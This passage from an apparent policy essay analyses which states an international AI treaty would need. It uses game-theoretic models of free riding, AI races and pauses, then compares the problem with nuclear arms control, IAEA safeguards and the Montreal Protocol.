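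The economist Scott Barrett applied the same three types to global problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Climate change depends on total emissions. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country where the virus was still spreading, and a single country with the right technology could deflect an asteroid.

Free riding is more tempting in some of these cases than in others. An islander who builds a poor dike floods their own house and everyone else's, while a laboratory can leave the vaccine to a better laboratory. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least when the weakest effort decides the result and most when the best effort does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

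The five tasks fall into these types roughly as follows.

| Task | What the result depends on | Likely effect of one superpower's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | The single best effort | Small for the report itself, though the absent government may ignore it |
| Common standards | Total effort | One large market doesn't accept the shared test results |
| Wider access to AI | Total effort | Others have to replace a large donor |
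| Verified limits on dangerous development | The weakest effort | The absent state can build what the members gave up |
| Handling of incidents | Total effort | Members get no warning of incidents that start in the absent state |

One good scientific report can serve every reader, and a second adds little. Rival governments must also choose to rely on it, but an absent superpower can't stop the others from doing so. Access to AI depends on the total effort of all contributors, because a data centre in Kenya is equally useful whoever pays for the chips. Such access is only partly a public good, since WAICO could refuse to train officials from non-member countries.

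Each regulator that adopts a standard also adds to its benefits, because accepting an existing test result saves the developer another round of testing. But states have little reason to free ride on a standard, because they benefit by using it. The greater danger is that the United States and China will each gather a group of countries around different standards.

AI incidents are harder to classify because containment and warning depend on participation in different ways. Containment depends on the weakest effort, since one country that failed to shut down an AI system spreading out of control could undo everyone else's work. Warning improves with each government that reports incidents, because each report adds to what the others know. Without the United States, the gap in reporting would be especially large, since most frontier developers are there.

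A limit on dangerous AI development depends on whoever complies least, because one laboratory can build the model that all the others have agreed not to build. Only states with the means to build frontier AI can undermine the limit this way, which includes the United States and China but not Laos. A partial limit may still help if it delays the danger and gives researchers time to make models safer.

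### How many states can a treaty hold?

No world government exists to make states join a treaty or punish them for leaving. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many states can be members of such a treaty.

In the simplest version of his model, all states are alike. A state that restrains itself pays a cost, *c*, and gives every state, itself included, a benefit, *b*. The cost is higher than the benefit, so no state would act alone. If *k* states join, each member gets:

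*kb* − *c*

The members gain by acting only if *kb* is at least *c*, so the smallest stable coalition is the first whole number at or above *c*/*b*. (If *c*/*b* is itself a whole number, a coalition of that size only breaks even.)

Suppose there are ten states, *b* is 1 and *c* is 2.5. Then *c*/*b* is 2.5, and the coalition needs three members.

| States that restrain themselves | Result for each member | Result for each outsider |
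|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | No outsiders |

If one of the three members left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would end up with nothing. That prospect keeps all three in the agreement. But a fourth state has no reason to join, because it already gets 3 as a non-member and would get only 1.5 by joining. The ten states gain 22.5 in total, out of a possible 75.

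Making cooperation more valuable doesn't lead more states to join. If *b* doubled to 2, members would benefit from restraint once two states had joined, so only two would join. If *b* stayed at 1 and restraint cost 9.5, members would benefit only if all ten states joined. All ten would then join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep nearly every country in only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

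People don't always behave as the model predicts. A laboratory experiment that closely followed its assumptions gave very limited support to two of its predictions: that more players cooperate when cooperation costs more, and that group size doesn't affect how many cooperate.

States also differ far more in AI than they do in this example. Suppose instead that there are two large states and 20 small ones. Each large state pays 2.5 to restrain its developers, which gives every state a benefit of 2. Each small state adds a benefit of only 0.02, or 0.4 for all 20. If everyone takes part, a large state's result is:

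2 + 2 + 0.4 − 2.5 = 1.9

If one large state stays out, the other's result is:

2 + 0.4 − 2.5 = −0.1

The remaining large state would stop too, so a single state's absence would remove the gain even though 21 of the 22 states were willing to take part.

The agreement could survive if the small states had more weight. At 0.05 each, they would add 1 in total, and the remaining large state would still gain 0.5. In this model, a large state's absence undoes the agreement only when the benefits from all the other members add up to less than the remaining large state's cost. On frontier AI, the rest of the world probably resembles the small states when they have less weight, since it has less than a fifth of the compute. Where the weakest effort decides the result, an absent superpower could cancel the benefit even if the others had more weight.

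### Clauses, payments and penalties

Negotiators have three main ways to deal with free riders. The simplest is a minimum-participation clause, which delays a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined. In the ten-state example, a treaty that took effect at three ratifications would protect the first two states from a loss. Most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, so Barrett suspected that the clauses usually help states coordinate more than they stop free riding. If two states matter far more than the rest, negotiators can name both in the clause, as some nuclear treaties do with particular states, but this gives each of them a veto.

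Members can also pay outsiders to join. In the ten-state example, if each of the three members paid a fourth state 0.6 to join, the newcomer would end up with 3.3 instead of 3, and the members with 0.9 each instead of 0.5. Everyone would be better off, but the deal wouldn't last, because an original member could then do better by leaving. The other three would still gain from continuing, so the leaver would get 3 instead of 0.9. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that, for this kind of reason, payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. They may do more when some countries suffer much more from a problem than others and are willing to pay for a solution.

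Trade penalties make staying out less attractive. In the ten-state example, an outsider that joins gives up 2.5 and gains 1 in benefits, so any penalty above 1.5 would make joining the better choice. All ten states could then gain 7.5 each.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested this idea with an empirical model of climate policy. Without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts in emissions. Small trade penalties could produce a large, stable coalition that made deep cuts. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021) acknowledged that the early models of such clubs covered a single period, which is a serious limitation when applying them to a technology that changes as fast as AI.

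Outsiders also have to believe that members will impose the penalty, even though it may hurt members too. The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was credible mainly because members feared leakage, meaning that if they cut production, it might move to countries outside the treaty. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

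The American chip controls penalise China, but unlike a climate club's penalties, they give it no reason to accept a limit on dangerous AI, because accepting one wouldn't free China from the controls. A club that tried to penalise the United States would risk retaliation, because some of its members would depend on American chips and software, which Washington could restrict.

### Many members or demanding rules

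States comply with most of the treaties they join, and the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that treaties therefore seldom need penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. More demanding treaties would need enforcement, and states avoid them because they can't or won't provide it.

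This creates a trade-off between the number of members and the strictness of the rules. Negotiators can attract more states by asking less of each one, but a treaty that every state is willing to sign would change almost nothing. Barrett described the choice as between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements. He thought broad agreements made more sense when the total cost of the work falls as more countries take part. Common standards for testing AI may fit that description, because regulators could share methods and results instead of each repeating the work. A strict limit on frontier AI would gain much less from having more members, since most countries have no frontier developers to restrain.

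### When the outsider can win a race

A country that free rides on a climate treaty saves some money and still benefits from less warming. If it stayed out of an agreement to limit frontier AI, it might also gain a military or economic lead over the members, which makes restraint much riskier for them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity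 of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that skill varies over a range as wide as care does, and that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. Each team then settles on this level of care, up to a maximum of 1:

care = 1 ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If two teams have an enmity of 1, each chooses a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full care and the risk disappears.

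On these numbers, persuading three of five teams to stop would reduce the danger even if the other two kept racing. This is one reason not to treat limits as purely a weakest-link problem. But the three teams would have to give up any chance of winning.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each knows how skilled both are, because a leader who knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety. This weakens the case for governments sharing information about their AI programmes before they have agreed on limits.

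### Would both sides prefer to stop?

Much of the disagreement about AI treaties is over whether the two powers face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race this way, assuming that a state cares about its capability relative to its rival's. Katzke and Futerman (2024) see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it were confident that the other would too. They argue that a race would bring such high risks of war and loss of control that a state focused on survival should prefer cooperation.

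*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both possibilities in one model. Two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale.

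In the case they call "informed enemies", a state gets nothing if its rival wins, and both have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence would take. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
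| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

If one state has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause even on its own once *C* reaches about 1, because it has little to gain from cutting corners. The other state will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes expert letters, opinion polls and government action in 2023 and 2024, but American policy has since moved the other way. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

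### How long could a pause last?

A pause also has to last after both sides agree to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader paused, the follower would catch up in about 12 months. It would take longer than six months because the follower learns partly from the leader's work, and has less left to learn as the gap closes.

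If both countries pause, each must still worry that the other will secretly continue. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would go faster the later it began. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, even though neither side has visibly advanced.

Gan assumes that successful cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, a mutual pause 2.5, an open race 1.0, and pausing while the other side races 0.6. Cheating is therefore worth 2.2 more than an open race, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more. To make cheating unattractive, the monitoring system must be able to detect it at this monthly rate:

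ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ catch-up time in months ≈ 0.383 ÷ catch-up time

The most monitoring that each country will pay for is the 1.5 it gains from the pause, divided by an assumed cost of 27:

1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056

Monitoring becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to start if it cost twice as much.

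The monitoring in this example has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a 32% chance of ending up in an open race makes cheating no better than complying. Governments might well want more certainty, which would cost more.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security mechanisms built into chips, similarly compares agreements by how large a lead the first state to cheat would gain. It finds that verification would probably make an agreement more stable if nobody could compromise the mechanisms, because a state that cheated would struggle to get far ahead.

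Gan's dates depend heavily on his assumptions. The main example uses milder risks than the scenario it is based on, in which an unrestrained takeoff has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the agreement is workable for only about three days. The dates are less useful than the general point that a visible lead can stay the same while the time to respond to cheating runs out.

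Gan's model also gives some support to pausing alone. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries pause for that long. But this result assumes that the first country to finish the race ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. Without that assumption, even a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%.

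### Where the models may mislead

All these models of rival states represent each government as one person with settled aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American politicians face frequent elections and may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interests. Companies also have their own policies, as Microsoft and Meta showed at the UN Dialogue's launch, so a superpower's developers may still take part when its government doesn't.

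Safety measures may also benefit the state that adopts them, and the more of the benefit it keeps, the less it needs a rival to join. Barrett's model assumes that a state acting alone loses more than it gains, but Barrett noted that this was not true of rich countries and the ozone layer. Each would have gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that it would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. A government that fears its own AI developers will lose control of a model may likewise have reason to restrict them whatever its rivals do. China already has binding domestic AI rules that no treaty requires.

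The costs and benefits are the most uncertain part. Nobody has measured *b*, *c* or *C* for AI, and governments would estimate them very differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind would race if it put *C* at 1, but if it put *C* at 4, it would pause if the leader did too. The US administration objects to international rules, so it would probably rate the cost of restraint as high and the benefit as low.

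If so, the United States isn't free riding on the other states' efforts, because it doesn't much want what they are trying to produce. Barrett considered it acceptable to penalise a free rider, but not a country that stays out because it has no interest in the goal.

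## Which states did nuclear agreements need?

Nuclear agreements are a common precedent in arguments about AI treaties. They are useful to compare because different countries stayed out of each one. For most of the period, two rival powers led in nuclear technology, a few other countries were years behind, and many of the rest wanted its civilian benefits.

The first attempt at a nuclear agreement failed because the Soviet Union, one of the two leading powers, rejected it. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once this system was working, the United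 States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later. Neither order was safe for both sides. Baruch's plan would have put foreign inspectors inside the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

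Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that even radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that the support can be tenuous or cynical.

### Three agreements that started without everyone

Later proposals were less ambitious. In 1953 President Eisenhower suggested an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before the IAEA could start, 18 states had to ratify its Statute, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) records that 20 states had ratified by 19 July 1957, including only one of those five, the Soviet Union. The other four ratified on 29 July, and the Statute took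 effect that day.

No single state could have blocked the agency. The four Western countries could have started it without Moscow, while Moscow would have needed at least two of them. The Statute reserved seats on the agency's Board of Governors for the five members most advanced in nuclear technology, but the Board takes most decisions by simple majority, so the leading powers could be outvoted. Both superpowers accepted these terms, probably because the agency had no power over their weapons.

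The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did restrict the superpowers. Fallout from nuclear tests was spreading around the world, so the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but still allowed them underground. It took effect "after its ratification by all the Original Parties", which were the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It had 125 parties by May 2026, according to CIL's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, an entry in a Singapore university's treaty database.

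France and China refused to join and together exploded more than 60 further devices in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the three original parties, which had set off more than 400 before the ban, stopped testing there. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, therefore considers the treaty a significant success for public health.

Fallout accumulates, so two countries that kept testing could reduce the treaty's benefit without cancelling it, whereas a single outsider might undo a limit on frontier AI. The ban was also easy for the superpowers to accept, because they could move their tests underground. Compliance was easy to check because other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from far away. Talks on a complete ban had failed partly because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

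The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divided countries into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states were those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those that joined the treaty promised not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire the bomb, and the treaty recognised its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

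To take effect, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and "forty other States signatory to this Treaty", according to the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It took effect in March 1970. France and China could stay out without delaying it, and did so until 1992.

France said it would behave as if it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's absence did more harm, because China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, so they could join later and keep their weapons. India had not, so it could have joined only by giving up the option of a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

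Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed lower, because American allies such as West Germany and Japan had less need for their own bombs while the United States promised to defend them.

### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares its material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then check the plants' records by counting fuel assemblies and by weighing and sampling material. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved anything between visits. Inspectors aim to notice in time if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

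This is difficult in a large plant. Suppose one processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements have an error of 1%:

8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kilograms

That is enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure, so inspectors can't rely on accounting alone.

Accounting also can't reveal material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Most countries have accepted it, but the NPT doesn't oblige them to.

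Nuclear inspection rules apply mainly to the states that renounced nuclear weapons. Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear-weapon member to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they offer. India, Pakistan and Israel accept inspections at particular plants.

When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must tell the country to correct the violation and inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also suspend the agency's help and ask for materials back. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the UN, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

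### A ban that any of 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Several governments didn't want to be bound while a potential nuclear power remained free to test. The treaty therefore takes effect only after ratification "by all States listed in Annex 2 to this Treaty". The annex names 44 countries that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

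In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball counted 188 signatures to the test-ban treaty but said that nine of the states that must ratify it before it takes effect had not done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) put total ratifications at 179. Even if the United States and China both ratified, North Korea could still keep the treaty out of force.

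Even so, the treaty has probably helped to stop testing. Its monitoring stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. They run provisionally, and Kimball considers them more effective than the negotiators expected. The American moratorium dates from 1992. China stopped testing in 1996, India and Pakistan held a short series of tests in 1998, and North Korea has not tested since 2017, according to Hall (2026), in *30 years later*.

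But until the treaty is in force, nobody can demand an inspection at short notice. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. The seismic data are inconclusive, and an inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter.

American policy on testing is also uncertain. In autumn 2025, President Trump directed the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests them. Officials' later statements didn't make clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. In October 2026, Kimball still described a return to explosive testing as a threat. The previous month, the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, had set off a chemical explosion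 underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, needed ratification by any 50 states. It took effect in January 2021, "90 days after the fiftieth instrument of ratification", although all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the negotiations. Its members agree easily with one another. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that they took nine decisions by consensus at that conference. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons unacceptable, but no nuclear-armed state has yet given up a weapon because of it.

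The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has probably influenced nuclear-armed states more than the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, even though only the latter is in force. But most of these states had their own reasons to stop testing, and several had stopped before the CTBT opened for signature.

### How suppliers restricted nuclear exports

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed a gap in the rules on nuclear trade. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. It had promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In response, seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on export rules. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part, as did France, which was still outside the NPT. The meetings grew into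 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

Much like the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group agrees on guidelines and lists of goods by consensus but leaves licensing to each government. At first, a buyer of nuclear equipment had to accept safeguards only on what it bought. Since 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state has normally had to accept them on all its nuclear activities.

The suppliers' group is the closest nuclear parallel to the American chip controls, since both restrict equipment that only a few countries can make. But the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the group to restrain other countries, whereas the United States aims its chip controls largely at China. The nuclear rules also allow a country to buy a reactor if it opens its plants to inspectors, and the chip controls offer no similar bargain.

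China stayed outside the suppliers' group until 2004, and its exports before then show how nuclear technology can bypass the group's controls when a supplier hasn't joined. It supplied a research reactor to Algeria in the 1980s and in 1991 agreed to build a power reactor in Pakistan. Even after joining, China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities. India placed its civilian plants under safeguards and promised to continue its moratorium on testing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Supporters argued that partial inspections were better than none. Critics replied that the exemption rewarded the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Both arguments had merit, but the exemption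 made it harder to tell other countries that the rules applied equally.

### What has happened to superpower arms control

None of the agreements described so far limited the size of the American or Soviet arsenals. The two countries negotiated those limits with each other, starting in 1972. The last of these treaties, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

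Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. By August the two governments were not holding talks, according to Kommersant.

China's absence mattered less when its arsenal was small. China now has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Its arsenal is now large enough that the United States wants it included in negotiations, but China argues that it shouldn't have to negotiate reductions with countries that have so many more warheads. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from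 unprecedented summit* (2026).

A similar problem had helped end a 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it complained mainly that Russia had broken it, but also that China remained free to build such missiles.

The NPT is also under strain. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over regional disputes, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with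 a whimper* (2026).

Members' obligations continue whether or not a conference agrees on a document, so the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, may have overstated the damage when he called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the problems go beyond Iran. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's original bargain. The attacks on Iran may also make other governments less confident that accepting inspections will protect them.

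### Which countries could stay out

| Agreement | Ratifications needed to take effect | Important absentees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute (1956) | 18 states, including three of five named ones | People's Republic of China, until 1984 | In force since 1957 |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | France and China | Original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere |
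| NPT (1968) | The same three states and 40 others | France and China, until 1992; India, Pakistan and Israel | Most countries without the bomb have stayed without it |
| CTBT (1996) | 44 named states | Nine of the 44, including the United States and China | Not in force, but open testing has stopped |
| Prohibition treaty (2017) | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states | In force, but no nuclear-armed state has disarmed under it |

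The partial test ban and the NPT needed both the United States and the Soviet Union, but survived without the next tier of nuclear powers. By analogy, a limit on frontier AI would need the United States and China but might work at first without France or the United Arab Emirates.

The NPT is a limited precedent for AI because it let the superpowers keep their weapons and stopped others from catching up, which gave both superpowers good reason to join. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to restrict the leading countries. The treaties on American and Soviet arsenals are a better precedent for that. They suggest that rivals can accept limits for decades if each can check that the other is complying, and that a country too weak to need including at the start can later become strong enough to cause trouble.

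The CTBT's monitoring network is a more encouraging precedent for bodies with lighter duties. It works even though neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty. But both have signed it and take part in the network, and the United States pays a large share of the cost. The United States has no comparable role in the UN Panel or WAICO.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Chips resemble fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, because few countries can make either and large quantities are hard to hide. However, the amount of material needed for a bomb has changed little since the 1940s, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about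 every eight months. At that rate, developers would need only an eighth as much after two years:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

A treaty that counted chips would have to keep lowering its limit, and would therefore cover more and more ordinary data centres.

Software is even less like uranium. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium, an inspector can find that it is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the copies.

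An AI treaty could make each government responsible for activities in its territory, as the NPT does. Many nuclear power plants belong to private companies, and IAEA inspectors visit them, so the fact that governments built nuclear weapons while companies build frontier AI matters less than it might seem. A bigger difference is that nuclear power companies don't need bombs to make a profit, whereas AI companies earn money from their most capable models, and a limit on those models would restrict their main business.

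Inspectors would also have a harder job. The level of enrichment shows how close uranium is to being usable in a bomb, but a data centre training a dangerous model can look like one training a harmless model or serving customers. Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would need access to records or equipment inside, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

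The NPT also exempts the states that already have the bomb from compulsory inspections. An AI agency that copied the safeguards system exactly would exempt the leading AI powers, so its inspections would cover France and Brazil but not the laboratories that build nearly all frontier models.

Some scholars reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, and that treating it like a weapon raises false hopes of containing it. They preferred rules for particular uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the knowledge needed to build capable models was already too widespread for non-proliferation to work, and that trying to enforce it would concentrate power in a few organizations.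 They wanted governments to build up society's defences instead.

These objections are strong against any attempt to stop AI in general from spreading, but weaker against a limit on the largest training projects, which still need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. If the same abilities later became cheap, though, such a limit would only delay their spread, so governments would still need the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

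Others think the history is useful even though the technologies differ. Matthijs Maas argued in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) that the nuclear record shows the spread of a powerful weapon isn't inevitable, and that communities of experts can help bring about arms control. He also warned that accidents can happen even when states keep their agreements.

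Timing is another reason for caution. Negotiators drafted the NPT more than 20 years after Hiroshima, when no government doubted what nuclear weapons could do. Governments still disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and they may not have 20 years to agree.

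## Which states did climate and ozone agreements need?

Several nuclear treaties could take effect only after certain named countries had ratified them. Ozone and climate treaties instead took effect once enough states had ratified and those states accounted for a large enough share of the pollution, so a country's power to delay a treaty depended on how much it polluted.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | US share | Share left without the US |
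|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | About 28% | About 72% |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 ratifications and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 36% | 64% |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 ratifications and 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 18% | 82% |

None of these conditions gave the United States a veto. But if the United States stayed out, the first two treaties needed nearly every other large polluter to join, so each could ask for something in return.

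### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, was thinning badly over Antarctica each spring. They suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause. It took effect in January 1989. *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required ratification by states with "at least two-thirds of 1986 estimated global consumption" of the chemicals it controlled.

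The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to cut their use of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level. Developing countries that used little of them had ten more years to comply. The treaty text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), also let producers exceed their production limits by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply those countries in the meantime.

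Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later rules also restricted exports to those countries and trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions if members agreed it was following the treaty's rules anyway.

China and India still stayed out. They had more than a third of the world's people and used few CFCs, but both expected to put refrigerators in many homes. If they had built CFC factories to do it, they could have offset much of other countries' cuts. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

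In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They agreed to provide $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and neither group can outvote the other. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

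The threat of trade restrictions and the offer of money came within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Barrett, the economist who modelled self-enforcing treaties, gives most weight to the trade restrictions. For China and India the money probably mattered more, since they had asked for it and joined only after they got it.

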